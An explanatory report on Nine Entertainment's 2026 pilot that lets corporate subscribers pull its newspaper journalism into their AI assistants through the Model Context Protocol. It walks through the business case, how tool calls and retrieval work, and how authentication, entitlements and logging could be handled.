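# Nine's trial of AI access to its news through the Model Context Protocol

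## What Nine announced in November 2026

In November 2026 Nine Entertainment, an Australian television, streaming and newspaper company, began a trial that lets organisations with business subscriptions use its journalism in their own AI tools. The trial covers five of Nine's news titles: *The Australian Financial Review*, a national business daily; *The Sydney Morning Herald*; *The Age*, from Melbourne; and the online titles *Brisbane Times* and Perth-based *WAtoday*. It runs on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools.

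The fullest account is Lagonsin's (2026) *Nine launches authenticated AI pilot for publishers*, which the trade site ChannelLife ran on 27 November. The headline is misleading because Nine is the publisher, and the customers are companies and other organisations that already hold a licence to read its journalism. *Nine trials AI access to news via MCP*, from iTnews, has a shorter description under its headline, which says corporate subscribers can "query" the reporting of the *Financial Review* and the *Herald* from inside their AI tools. It mentions only two of the five titles that Lagonsin lists.

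Nine has given no worked example, so this one is hypothetical. An analyst at a pension fund wants to know what has happened this month at a mining company in which the fund owns shares. Without the pilot, she would search the *Financial Review* website, read four or five articles and perhaps paste some of them into an AI tool for a summary. With the pilot, she would ask the AI tool her employer already provides, which would fetch Nine's coverage under the fund's subscription and write its answer from that.

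### The basic terms

A language model is an AI system that reads and produces text. People usually use one through an AI assistant, an application that takes a question, sends it to a language model with any other material it has gathered, and shows the reply. Microsoft's Copilot is an AI assistant. Many large companies also run their own assistants, connected to internal documents and databases.

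Language models learn from a large body of text, and their training stops at some date. A model with no other source therefore has no information about a takeover bid that a company announced this morning, and it may give a confident wrong answer. The common remedy is grounding, in which the assistant finds text relevant to the question and gives both to the model. The model then bases its answer on that text without being trained on it.

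Nine's journalism already serves this purpose in Microsoft's Copilot, which anyone can use. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced an agreement that lets Copilot ground its answers in the text of Nine's articles, including text that non-subscribers can't see. Copilot shows headlines, snippets and summaries, and directs users to Nine's sites for the full story. AdNews' *Nine closes AI content deal with Microsoft* (2026) lists the same five titles that the pilot covers.

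An API, or application programming interface, is a documented way for one program to request data from another. A publisher with an API lets a customer's software request articles without anyone visiting a web page. But each publisher's API has its own formats and rules, so the customer's developers have to write and maintain code for each one.

A masthead is a newspaper title, in print and online. A business subscriber is an organisation that pays for its staff to have access. Nine calls this a "B2B subscriber", short for business-to-business.

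### What is new for a subscriber

Some corporate AI systems already used Nine's articles before November. The company offered APIs to business customers, and in August its chief executive, Matt Stanton, told investors that Nine was licensing content to large Australian companies "to ground their in-house LLMs" (large language models), according to Nine Entertainment's *2026 Final Results Announcement* (2026). So a bank with capable developers and the right contract could probably have built something like the analyst's tool a year ago.

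The pilot changes how customers connect to Nine's journalism. According to Lagonsin, it adds a standardised layer to the existing APIs, which Nine hopes will reduce the technical work of bringing that journalism into corporate tools. Nine describes the layer as plug-and-play. A customer whose assistant already supports MCP should need much less Nine-specific code.

How much that saves depends on the customer. A company that has already connected its systems to Nine's APIs has done most of the work, but would find it easier to maintain the connection and add other tools later. A subscriber that never built a connection, because it had no developers to spare or because one publisher did not justify the effort, stands to gain far more. Nine has not said which kind of customer is taking part.

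### The company

Most Australians know Nine as a television network. *Media interests* (2026), a profile by the country's broadcasting regulator, ACMA, lists a commercial television licence for Nine in each of Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Adelaide and Perth. In March 2026 Nine completed its purchase of QMS, an outdoor advertising business. It sold its radio stations in April and its regional television stations, in Darwin and northern New South Wales, in June. It also owns Stan, a streaming service with about 2.3 million paying subscribers.

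Nine Entertainment's continuing businesses brought in A$2.19 billion in revenue in the year to June 2026. Television, including the free streaming service 9Now, contributed A$1.03 billion, Stan A$569 million, publishing A$518 million, and three months of QMS A$77 million.

The mastheads make up most of the publishing division and account for a larger share of Nine's profit than of its revenue. They earned A$153 million before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation on revenue of A$460 million, a margin of about 33%. Television earned A$134 million on more than twice the revenue. The mastheads have around 510,000 subscribers, but Nine does not separate individuals from organisations in that total, so the size of the market for the pilot is unknown.

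### How Nine describes the pilot

Nine's public description of the design is short and gives more statements of intent than technical detail. Most of the information is in four of those statements, all from Lagonsin's report.

The first concerns authentication, which means proving who a user or program is. Customers must authenticate before they can bring Nine's journalism into their AI tools. This separates the pilot from the Copilot agreement, which Nine describes as serving non-subscribers, and from the open web, where an AI company's software may collect whatever a page shows to any visitor. Nine has not described the login method or said whether each employee signs in or the organisation signs in once for everybody.

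Nine also says that access takes place within the subscriber's "own enterprise environment". This could mean software that the subscriber runs on machines it controls, or it could include a corporate account with an assistant hosted by an outside technology company. Nine has not made clear which it means. The difference matters to a publisher because in the second case an article's text passes through another company's computers on its way to the analyst.

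Nine says this arrangement preserves its direct relationship with customers, maintains attribution and provenance, and protects its intellectual property. Attribution means naming and linking the source of a statement in an answer. Provenance is a record of where a piece of text came from and whether anybody has altered it. Nine aims to keep its journalism identifiable as its own inside the customer's tools, but it has not explained what would keep its name attached to a fact once a language model has rewritten the sentence that contained it.

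Nine says it has been designing and testing the product with a group of business clients, and that a broader commercial launch will follow. Tory Maguire, the company's managing director of publishing, put that launch in early 2027 and called the testers "our premier corporate subscribers". Working with these clients is a sensible way to learn what they need, but a weaker way to learn what ordinary business subscribers would pay for, because the testers are presumably among Nine's keenest clients and have helped to shape the product. The timetable is also tight, because an early 2027 launch leaves a few months at most, with the Australian summer holidays in the middle.

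Nine describes the pilot as part of a wider plan to give each kind of reader a different form of access. Non-subscribers see its journalism through Copilot, business customers get authenticated products, and individual subscribers are due to get AI features that Nine has not yet described. Nine also calls the pilot the first authenticated business MCP service of its kind in Australia.

### The reasons Nine gives

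In the statement that Lagonsin quotes, Stanton said AI tools "are only as reliable as the context powering them". He argued that businesses now use these tools widely and need dependable reporting, which Nine can supply "directly where they work". A model does answer questions about this week's news much better when it is given a good article, but it can still misread an accurate one.

Stanton's second reason is commercial. He said the pilot shows how Nine is protecting its intellectual property while building "durable, high-margin commercial opportunities" around what it owns. High margins are plausible because Nine has already paid for the reporting and runs the APIs, so serving one more customer through the new layer should cost little. But the margin also depends on the price, and Nine hasn't published the price or the cost.

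He also said that Nine's digital publishing business "has moved firmly past its inflection point" and that growth in digital subscriptions was central to its strategy. The company's figures partly support this. Nine Entertainment reported that the mastheads' digital subscription revenue grew by 15% in the year to June 2026, their third consecutive year of double-digit growth in subscription revenue. Most of the 15% came from a 14% rise in average revenue per subscriber, while the number of subscribers grew little.

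Growth then slowed to half its earlier rate. At its annual general meeting in early November, about three weeks before news of the pilot, Nine reported that digital subscription revenue had risen by 7% in the September quarter, according to The Bull's *Nine Entertainment Shares Bouncing off Lows, Add 22% on Week* (2026). One quarter doesn't establish a trend, and 7% is still healthy for a newspaper business, but the slowdown fits poorly with talk of an inflection point.

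Falling advertising and television revenue help explain why Nine would want more from its existing subscribers. Over the year to June, the mastheads' print advertising fell by 12% and their digital advertising by 8%. Television revenue dropped by 6% in the September quarter, and The Bull reported that Nine had raised its three-year savings target from A$160 million to at least A$180 million. Nine could increase subscription income by finding new subscribers or by giving existing ones a reason to pay more. The pilot looks like an attempt at the second, although Nine has not said that access through MCP will cost extra. It may instead include the service in existing contracts and hope that fewer clients cancel.

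Maguire bases her case on a contrast between two sorts of customer. Licensing to technology platforms "builds reach", she said, while serving paying business subscribers inside their own AI systems is how Nine can "unlock deep, structural value". Her reasoning is presumably that a platform deal puts the technology company between the publisher and the reader. That company pays the publisher and designs the screen on which the journalism appears, and the reader may never visit the newspaper. In the pilot, the organisation that uses the articles pays Nine for them, and Nine keeps the contract and direct contact with the customer. The advantage could be smaller than it sounds if the customer's assistant comes from one of the same technology companies, because that company would still control how the answer looks.

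She also said that business clients already rely on the mastheads for critical commercial decisions, and that MCP removes technical barriers so that the journalism can plug into their systems "just like a leading SaaS platform" (software rented over the internet). Nine gave no usage figures to support the first claim. It is believable for the *Financial Review*, which Australian executives and investors read for their work. It is harder to judge for *Brisbane Times* or *WAtoday*, whose local news is less obviously useful to a corporate research team, though it might be useful to a company with property or staff in those cities.

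### What Nine has not disclosed

The announcement leaves out most of what a prospective customer, or a rival publisher, would want to know.

- **Clients.** Nine has not named the organisations in the test group, or given their number or their industries.
- **Price.** The service could come with an existing licence, carry a separate fee or charge by use. Nine has not said which, for the pilot or for the 2027 launch.
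- **Supported assistants.** An open standard should in principle allow many assistants to connect. In practice products differ in how much of a standard they support, and corporate IT departments restrict what staff may plug in. Nine has published no list. Copilot appears in its statements only in connection with the separate Microsoft agreement.
- **Archive depth.** Nine has not said how far back the articles go. For the analyst with the mining company, a month of coverage would do. Somebody checking a director's record before an acquisition might need fifteen years of it.
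- **What the assistant receives.** The tool might get whole articles, extracts or summaries that Nine has prepared. Both the usefulness of the service and the risk to Nine's copyright depend heavily on this.
- **Usage limits.** A person reads perhaps a few dozen articles in a day, and an assistant working through a long research task can request hundreds in minutes. Nine has not announced a cap, or said whether customers may store what they retrieve.

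Nine has not said how it will measure the pilot's success. It could use the number of questions that staff ask, the accuracy of the answers, contract renewals or new revenue. These measures could easily conflict, since heavy use at no extra charge would please the clients but earn Nine nothing directly. Maguire's wording suggests that the launch does not depend on any such test. She said Nine is learning alongside its clients now so that it can deliver a better product "when we scale in early 2027".

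## How an AI assistant gets an article through the Model Context Protocol

The saving that Nine hopes to offer its business customers depends on many assistants and many sources of data sharing one standard.

### Why a common standard helps

Suppose there are 10 AI assistants and 20 sources of data to connect them to, such as newspapers, share-price services and document stores. Without a standard, somebody has to write a connector for each pairing of an assistant with a source, which takes 10 × 20 = 200 connectors. With a standard, the maker of each assistant and the owner of each source implement it once, which takes 10 + 20 = 30 implementations. Adding an eleventh assistant would take 20 new connectors without the standard, but only one new implementation with it.

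Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024 because, it said, every new data source "requires its own custom implementation".

The reduction is rarely as large as 200 to 30, because nobody needs every pairing. A bank with one assistant and 20 sources would need only 20 connectors without the standard. With it, the assistant has to support MCP and the sources' owners have to build 20 servers, which makes 21 pieces of work. The bank still has less to do, because other companies do nearly all of that work. Each owner benefits too, since the server it built for one bank also works for the next customer.

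A publisher can also reach several assistants with one product. The American political news company POLITICO is testing an MCP service for its energy coverage that works inside Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, according to Editor and Publisher's *POLITICO begins testing MCP linking its energy journalism to AI tools*. MCP standardises the messages between programs, not what the programs offer, so two newspapers that both use it can still have quite different search functions, archives and contracts.

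### The programs involved

For example, an analyst at a bank might ask her assistant in late November 2026 what *The Australian Financial Review* has reported that month about Acme Mining, an invented company.

Model Context Protocol (2026), the open-source project that maintains the standard, divides the work among three programs. The host is the AI assistant that the analyst uses. Inside the host, a separate MCP client holds the connection to each outside source. An MCP server at the other end of each connection offers data or functions. The assistant handles all outside communication for the language model, which is not one of the three programs.

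An MCP server can run on the user's computer, for example to open files there, or on a remote machine that many assistants reach over the internet. Nine hasn't described its server, but the pilot is built on the company's existing APIs, so it probably uses a remote server that converts each assistant's request into a request to those APIs and returns the result.

The server should receive only what it needs for the task. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the part of the specification that defines these roles, specifies that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. If the analyst has discussed a confidential takeover with her assistant, that discussion should stay inside the bank's system.

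The assistant does, however, send the user's search terms to the publisher. If a bank's assistant searches for the same small mining company forty times in a week, the publisher could learn something about the bank's plans. The search box on the *Financial Review* website carries the same risk, but an assistant might add a word such as "takeover" that a careful analyst would not have typed. To prevent leaks, the protocol's specification recommends that assistants show users the inputs to a tool before sending them.

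### Tools, resources and prompts

An MCP server can offer tools, resources and prompts, and the main difference is who decides to use them.

- A **tool** is a function that the model can ask to run, such as a search of an archive. The model selects it.
- A **resource** is a piece of data with its own address, such as the text of one article. The assistant decides when to read it and how much of it to give the model.
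- A **prompt** is a ready-made instruction that the user picks, often from a menu.

A newspaper could use all three by offering a search tool, making each article a resource, and adding a prompt called "Company briefing". The user would enter a company's name, and the prompt would contain instructions for the model to search the last 30 days and list what it finds by date. Nine has not said which of these its server has. iTnews describes subscribers who "query" Nine's reporting, which suggests at least one search tool.

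### One question from start to finish

This example uses invented tool names, `search_articles` and `get_article`, because Nine has not published its own. The order of events and the message format follow the current specification, dated July 2026.

Somebody at the bank first adds the address of Nine's server to the assistant and logs in. In the current version of MCP, each request states the protocol version the client uses and the optional features it supports, so the server can handle it without an opening exchange or any stored information from earlier requests. If the server doesn't support that version, it replies with the versions it does support, and the client tries again with one they share. The client can get this information in advance by sending an optional `server/discover` request.

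Next, the client sends a `tools/list` request to find out what the server can do. The reply gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary English and a schema, a formal list of the inputs the tool accepts. The description of `search_articles` might be "Search news articles by company, topic, masthead and date". Its schema might require search words and allow a masthead and two dates. The assistant adds Nine's tools to those from its other servers and gives the model the whole list with the analyst's question.

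The model now selects a tool or answers without one. For this reason, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), another part of the specification, describes tools as "model-controlled". Developers have trained current models to produce a structured request, with a tool's name and inputs, whenever the question and a tool's description seem to match. The assistant detects the request, holds back the answer and routes the request to the right client. It may ask the analyst for approval before sending it. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but doesn't require this.

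The client then sends the tool call to Nine's server. MCP uses a general message format called JSON-RPC, in which one program asks another to run a named function. Like the specification's own examples, this one leaves out the version and feature fields:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_articles",
    "arguments": {
      "query": "Acme Mining",
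      "masthead": "afr",
      "from_date": "2026-11-01",
      "to_date": "2026-11-27"
    }
  }
}
```

The analyst asked about "this month", and the model has converted that into two dates. The server runs the search and replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "Showing 5 of 14 articles. 1. Acme Mining cuts copper forecast, 24 November 2026, article 48213. 2. ..."
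      }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The client uses the number 7 to match the reply to its request. The assistant gives the text in the middle to the model.

The model has only headlines so far. It can call `get_article` for each of the five articles, and the server returns their full text. MCP would also have let Nine return links to resources, which the assistant then fetches, or structured data with the headline, author, date and web address in separate fields. Separate fields would help an assistant that is meant to show the source of each statement, because it wouldn't have to find the address in a paragraph.

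Finally, the assistant adds the articles to the model's input. The model may search again if the articles raise a new question, or it may write the answer that the analyst reads. The project describes MCP as a protocol only for exchanging context, so it sets no rules for how an application uses its language model or manages the text it receives. The accuracy of the answer and what happens to the articles afterwards depend on the assistant and on the contract between Nine and the bank.

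### How much room the articles take

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Developers measure this text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common rule of thumb for English is 0.75 words to a token, so five 800-word articles, or 4,000 words, come to about 5,300 tokens.

If a model's input limit is 200,000 tokens, which is modest for 2026, the five articles fill less than 3% of it. All 14 articles from the search would need about 15,000 tokens, so the assistant has room to read them all when the question covers one company over one month. A year of coverage at the same rate would be 168 articles and about 179,000 tokens, which would nearly fill the model's input. The assistant would then have to choose which articles to read, or summarise them in batches.

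The articles also cost money to process, since companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token. An assistant normally resends the earlier conversation to the model with each new question. If the analyst asks ten follow-up questions, the model processes her five articles eleven times, or about 59,000 tokens in all. Many of these companies give a discount on repeated text.

Tool descriptions also take up room in the model's input. Hiraoku (2026), in *MCPはなぜ復権したのか* ("Why has MCP made a comeback?"), attributes part of an earlier backlash against MCP to assistants that loaded every tool definition and search result into it at once. Some developers preferred command-line programs, which an AI system could consult as needed and whose output it could trim before loading it. Newer assistants can load only the definitions needed for a question. Nine's server would presumably add few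 tools, but a large bank might connect dozens of servers.

### How this differs from an ordinary API

When a user asks a question, a model using MCP decides which requests to send, when to send them and what to do with the replies, based on the tool descriptions. With an ordinary API, a developer programs those decisions in advance.

This lets the model handle questions that no developer planned for. If the analyst asks whether *The Age* covered the copper forecast differently, the model can search that masthead too without new code. But its behaviour is also less predictable. The same question may lead to different searches on different days, and the bank may find it hard to work out why.

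Some jobs still suit an API better. A bank that wants a nightly file of every article mentioning any of the 300 companies it lends to should write a fixed program that calls the API, which would be cheaper than using a language model and less likely to miss a company. Nine seems to expect both kinds of use, since Lagonsin reports that the pilot complements the existing APIs.

The API and MCP also differ when the publisher changes something. If Nine added a filter for the journalist's name, a customer's developers would have to edit their API program to use it. An MCP client would pick up the new input the next time it fetched the list of tools. But Nine could also reword a description and unintentionally make models select the tool less often, even if nobody at the bank had changed the system.

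### How it differs from training

To train a model on Nine's articles, a developer would run the text through the model and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The weights would then hold traces of the articles mixed with everything else the model had learned from. The model might do better on general questions about Australian business, but it would still lack anything published after its training and could not reliably give the date or web address of an older article. Removing a particular article from the weights would also be difficult.

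Grounding through MCP does not change the model's weights. The articles are part of the model's input for one conversation, and the next conversation starts without them unless the assistant has saved them. A correction that Nine makes at noon can reach an analyst who asks at one o'clock. If the bank cancels its subscription, Nine can refuse the next request. A publisher that wants to keep charging for access therefore has strong reasons to prefer grounding.

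However, MCP doesn't stop the assistant's operator from storing an article once the assistant has received it and later training a model on it. Only a contract, the law or the operator's own policy would prevent that.

### How retrieval can fail

The analyst may get a bad answer even if every program works as designed.

The simplest failure is that the model never calls the tool. If Acme Mining is a large company, the model will have learned a lot about it in training and may give a fluent answer that is a year out of date. It may also use a general web search instead, if the bank's assistant has one. Naming the *Financial Review* in the question makes the right call more likely. The bank can also instruct its assistant to search Nine's server for every question about company news. Another possible cause is that the model confuses two tools, since two servers may each offer one called `search`.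 The specification recommends that assistants tell them apart, for instance by adding the name of the source.

The model may also call the tool but search badly. A search for a company's name can miss articles that use an earlier or later name, a subsidiary's name or an abbreviation. Because the model's training ended months or years ago, it can easily search for November of the wrong year unless the assistant supplies today's date.

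The server can catch some of these mistakes. If the model sends a date in the wrong format, the server should return an error that explains the problem, and the assistant should pass the explanation to the model so that it can try again. But a search for the wrong term causes no error. If the model searches for Acme's stock exchange code and the articles use only the company's name, the server returns no results and marks the call as a success. The assistant may then tell the analyst that the *Financial Review* has reported nothing about Acme this month, and she has little reason to doubt it.

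In the worked example, the model read five of the 14 articles. If the sixth reported that Acme's finance director had resigned, the answer would omit this but still read as smoothly as a complete one. MCP has a standard way to page through a long list of tools but not through search results, so Nine would have to build that into the tool. Returning the total number of matches, as the invented reply does, would also help, because the model could then fetch more or warn the analyst that it read only some of them. Extracts carry a similar risk, because the opening paragraphs of a news story often contain the allegation, with the company's denial further down.

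The specification requires servers to limit how often a client can call their tools, so an assistant working through 300 companies might be cut off partway. If a connection breaks while the server is sending a reply, the reply is lost and the client has to send a new request, according to the July 2026 list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Responsibility for these failures is divided between Nine, which controls the tool descriptions, the search engine and the number of results, and the bank or the company that supplies its assistant, which controls the model and its instructions. Nine has published no figures on how often its testers' assistants find the right articles, and a figure from one client might not apply to another that uses a different model.

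### History and the 2026 revision

David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created MCP at Anthropic, which released it as open-source software in November 2024. At first Claude's desktop application could connect only to servers on the user's own computer, and support for remote servers came later. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reports more than 10,000 active public servers by then and lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot among the rival products that had already adopted MCP. For a publisher, the transfer lowers the risk that one AI company will alter MCP to suit its own assistant, although the same maintainers still run the project. *Two Years of MCP Builders*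 (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that more than 2,500 people have contributed to it.

On 28 July 2026 the project released its largest revision so far. In earlier versions, a client and server exchanged opening messages and could then hold a session, in which later requests depended on earlier ones. Enterprise AI World's *The Agentic AI Foundation Updates Core Features of the Model Context Protocol* explains that this made large services awkward to run. An operator with several machines had to keep sending each customer to the same one, or give all the machines a shared record of every session. The new version has no sessions, so any machine can answer any request. If hundreds of analysts queried Nine's server on the morning that the big mining companies report their profits, Nine could add machines to handle the load.

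Two smaller changes would also help a publisher. Each request now carries the tool's name in its header, outside the main message. An operator can therefore count or limit calls without opening the message, according to the release notes from Model Context Protocol (2026), which would help Nine if it decided to charge by use. Lists of tools now carry an expiry time and a mark that shows whether different users may share a stored copy. If Nine offered an archive search only to some subscribers, it could mark their list as private.

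The revision also creates work because it is incompatible with software that relies on sessions. On the day of the release, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) described support in Claude's own products as still on the way. Nine hasn't said which version its server uses. If the server supported only the newest version, it would shut out clients whose assistants have not been updated. Large companies tend to upgrade slowly, so Nine may have to support an older version as well. In November, Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026) announced in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* that the maintainers now plan two releases a year. Under a policy they adopted in July, the maintainers will give at least twelve months' notice before they remove a feature.

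## How a subscriber's right to the content is checked

In the worked example, somebody at the bank logged in before the analyst asked her question. The word "authenticated" in Nine's announcement refers to that login. MCP doesn't require one, so a public library could run an MCP server that answers anybody. If Nine did that, it would be giving its paywalled articles away. To sell access, its server must identify which organisation is asking and what that organisation has paid for.

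Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the part of the specification that covers access, makes its sign-in process optional but recommends it for servers that assistants reach over the web. Nine could use another method, such as an API key (a long password that a program sends with each request), and still call the service MCP. Lagonsin reports only that customers can "authenticate securely". The recommended process is the most likely choice because it would let Nine serve many assistants without a separate arrangement for each.

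### Identity, permission and subscription

Suppose the bank pays for *The Australian Financial Review* but not for *The Age*, and lets only its research staff use Nine's server.

Authentication establishes who is asking, and someone without an account fails this check. Authorisation determines what an authenticated person or program may do. A teller in one of the bank's branches can prove who he is, but his request fails because the bank hasn't given branch staff access. Entitlement is what the subscription covers. The analyst can prove her identity and has permission to search, and she can read the *Financial Review* because the bank subscribes to it. Her request for an article from *The Age* should still fail because the bank's subscription doesn't cover it.

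The bank and Nine each hold part of the information needed for these decisions. The bank knows who works in research, and Nine knows which titles the bank has bought. Lagonsin lists the five titles in the pilot but doesn't say whether every client gets all of them.

### The sign-in process

MCP bases its process on OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. The program gets an access token instead, which works like a temporary pass. OAuth's name for the service that checks the login and issues the token is the "authorization server", but "login service" is plainer. With the analyst's assistant and Nine's server, the current specification would work like this:

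1. The MCP client sends a request without a token. Nine's server refuses it with the code 401, the web's standard reply to a missing or invalid login. The refusal points to a short document about the server and should list the permissions, or scopes, that the request needs.
2. The client reads the document, which names the login service that the server trusts. It then fetches the login service's own description, which gives the addresses for signing in and collecting tokens. Nobody at the bank has to enter these by hand.
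3. The client identifies itself, so that the login service can tell which program wants access. Nine could register approved assistants in advance, or the client could supply the address of a document that describes it.
4. The client opens the login page in the analyst's browser. She signs in and approves the access. Her password goes to the login service and never to the assistant.
5. The login service sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code, and the client exchanges the code for an access token.
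6. The client repeats its original request with the token attached. It has to attach the token to every later request as well.

The one-time code passes through the browser, where another program might intercept it. To guard against this, the client generates a random secret before it opens the login page and sends the login service a scrambled version that nobody can feasibly unscramble. It sends the secret itself only when it exchanges the code for a token. The login service scrambles the secret in the same way and checks that the result matches the version it received earlier, so a thief who has the code but not the secret can't get a token. This method is called PKCE. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a client to refuse to continue if the login service doesn't advertise support for PKCE.

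MCP leaves the format of the token open. It may be a random string that the server looks up, or it may carry information that the server can read directly. An invented token of the readable kind could contain the following:

| Content | Invented value | What Nine's server would check |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Nine's login service | The server trusts this service |
| Audience | Nine's MCP server | The token is for this server and no other |
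| Subject | User 5521 | The account exists and is active |
| Organisation | Bank 17 | The bank has a current subscription |
| Scope | Search and read articles | The scope covers the tool in the request |
| Expiry | 10.15 am | That time has not passed |

The specification requires the audience check because an assistant may hold tokens for dozens of servers. A criminal who ran one of them could try the tokens he received there on Nine's server, but the check means that Nine's server will reject them.

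Nine's pilot adds MCP to the company's existing APIs. The MCP specification forbids a server to pass a client's token on to another service, so Nine's server would need separate credentials for the APIs. If it used the same credentials for every customer, the APIs could not distinguish the bank's requests from a law firm's, and the MCP server would have to enforce each subscription.

### Checking what the bank has bought

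A valid token doesn't prove that the bank has paid for a particular article. If the bank subscribes only to the *Financial Review*, the scope "search and read articles" would also let it read *The Age*. Nine could create a separate scope for each masthead, but the bank might drop a title while a token was still valid. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists it as a common mistake to rely on a token's scopes without further checks on the server. It is safer to look up the bank's current subscription at every request.

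Bloomberg, the financial data company, does roughly this. Lagonsin (2026), in *Bloomberg launches Enterprise MCP for AI data access*, reports that the company checks what a firm is entitled to access before it returns data to an AI agent. Clients can license particular categories of content, and Bloomberg limits how many securities and data fields one call can return. Such a limit also protects against a legitimate customer whose software tries to copy the whole database. For a newspaper, the equivalent would be a maximum number of articles per call.

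Nine also has to decide how its server should refuse a request. MCP's standard reply to a token that lacks a permission is code 403, and the client should respond by seeking a token with more permissions. That may send the analyst back to the login page. Logging in again would help if the bank had access to *The Age* and her assistant hadn't asked for it, but if the bank never bought the title, she would get the same refusal.

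An ordinary tool error, such as "Your organisation's subscription does not include *The Age*", would work better, because the model could then tell the analyst what is missing. The worst choice would be to leave *The Age* out of the search results without saying so, since she might conclude that the paper had not covered the subject.

A server can't check every condition of a licence. The *Financial Review* already sells an enterprise licence for AI use, and GXpress' *Relaunched AFR 'agnostic to tools of modern business'* quotes the publisher as limiting it to internal use. Nine's server can confirm that a request comes from a subscribing bank, but it can't detect an analyst there pasting the answer into a report for outside investors, so the contract has to cover that.

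### When the employer manages sign-in

Individual sign-in suits a person with a few connections, but a bank with 2,000 research staff and 30 MCP servers would need 60,000 separate approvals to give everyone full access. When somebody leaves, the bank would have to find and cancel that person's approvals one by one. An analyst might also connect her personal subscription to the bank's assistant by mistake, and Nine would then be serving a company on a consumer account.

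Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an optional MCP extension that lets an employer's identity provider decide who gets access. The identity provider is the system that holds staff accounts and lets people sign in once for email and other work software. The analyst signs in to her assistant with her usual work account. When the assistant needs Nine's server, the client asks the bank's identity provider for a signed statement about her, addressed to Nine's login service. The identity provider first checks the bank's policy, which may depend on her department, her role or other conditions. If the policy allows access, the client takes the statement to Nine's login service, which verifies the signature and issues an ordinary access token without showing her a login page.

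The bank can then manage access to Nine's journalism along with everything else. Access might change when staff join, change departments, are promoted or leave, which are the examples the Agentic AI Foundation gives. If the analyst moves from research to a branch, her access can end when the bank changes her group.

The guide describes such revocation as immediate, which seems a little too strong. In the process it sets out, the client goes to the bank's identity provider before it gets a token, not before each search. If Nine issued a token at 9.55 and the bank removed the analyst at 10.00, the token could therefore keep working until it expired. Short token lifetimes keep the delay small.

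InfoQ (2026) cites a further limitation from the writer Ehsan Hosseini, that control over a connection is not control over each action. The bank's identity provider can authorize the analyst to connect to Nine's server, but it doesn't determine whether she should search for a company the bank is secretly working on.

The identity provider, the assistant and the publisher's server must all support the extension, which is off by default in each. When the Model Context Protocol project declared the extension stable, Okta was the only supported identity provider. The first assistants to support it were Anthropic's Claude products and Visual Studio Code, a Microsoft program for writing software. The first servers came from makers of workplace software, such as Atlassian and Figma, and none came from a news publisher. Nine's phrase "own enterprise environment" could equally describe company-managed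 sign-in or an ordinary login.

### Named users and whole organisations

A publisher can sell access to named people or to an organisation as a whole. With named users, Nine would know who made each request. It could count how many people use the service, notice a login that seems to be in use in two cities at once, and block one person without affecting the rest. But somebody would have to keep the list of names up to date.

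Giving access to a whole organisation is simpler for a large client, and Nine has done it before. Mumbrella's *Three strategic questions crucial to Nine Publishing's future* describes Campus Access, a licence for whole universities that began at the University of Sydney. *New pilot launched to connect trusted scholarship with AI-powered research* (Clough, 2026) describes a similar trial by Oxford University Press, which uses MCP to connect universities' own AI systems to the publisher's academic content.

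The simplest technical setup gives the bank's assistant one set of credentials for all employees. Nine would then see the bank as a single customer, and the bank would have to work out which employee had made, say, ten thousand requests overnight. A leaked credential would also expose the whole account.

With company-managed sign-in, the bank can hold one subscription for everybody, while the identity provider's signed statement includes an identifier for each employee and, optionally, an email address. If the bank used a meaningless code as the identifier and left out the email address, Nine could count users and block individual ones without learning anybody's name.

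### Requests from automated agents

An AI agent may work overnight with nobody present to sign in. For example, it might check the news on 300 borrowers and leave a summary for the morning.

The agent may use a login that the analyst approved earlier. A login service can issue an access token along with a refresh token, which lets the client get new access tokens without further approval from her. Nine's server would then receive requests from her account at 3 am, and Nine might be unable to tell whether she or her software made them.

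Alternatively, the agent can have its own identity. Model Context Protocol's *OAuth Client Credentials* describes an optional extension in which a program proves its identity directly to the login service. The program can send either a fixed secret or a short statement signed with a private key that never leaves the bank. The project recommends the signed statement. A fixed secret may stay valid for months, and anyone who obtains it can pose as the agent until the bank replaces it. In one of the project's code examples, a signed statement expires after 300 seconds.

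Giving an agent a separate identity makes the records clearer, but it doesn't fit a licence for named users. If one agent writes a briefing for 200 people, Nine's server records one reader. Nine's contracts will need to specify whether an agent counts as a user, which also affects the price.

### What the publisher can log

Because each request carries a token, Nine's server could record which organisation, and often which person, made it, along with the time, the tool, the search terms, any dates or mastheads specified, and the articles returned. It could also record failures, such as repeated requests for a title that the bank hasn't bought. The server would not normally receive the final answer, so Nine couldn't tell whether the user had read an article or whether the model had ignored it.

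Publishers need such records to investigate misuse and, if they choose, to charge by use. The records also show which reporting customers value. Two media technologists, Lucky Gunasekara and Florent Daudens, hope that MCP and similar tools will give publishers more control over what AI agents can read, on what terms and for what payment, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Publishers would find it hard to enforce such terms without a log.

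The bank should keep its own log too. The Model Context Protocol recommends that assistants record their use of tools for audit. If Nine's bill showed 90,000 requests and the bank's log showed 60,000, Nine and the bank could at least start looking for the cause.

### Client confidentiality

Search terms can hint at a client's plans, as in the earlier example of repeated searches for one mining company. A log stores those terms on the computers of a company whose reporters compete to break news of deals. Searches that look routine individually can also hint at plans when read together. For example, a week's requests for Acme's largest shareholders, its chief executive's past statements on takeovers and the foreign investment rules for copper mines could suggest that a client is considering a takeover of Acme.

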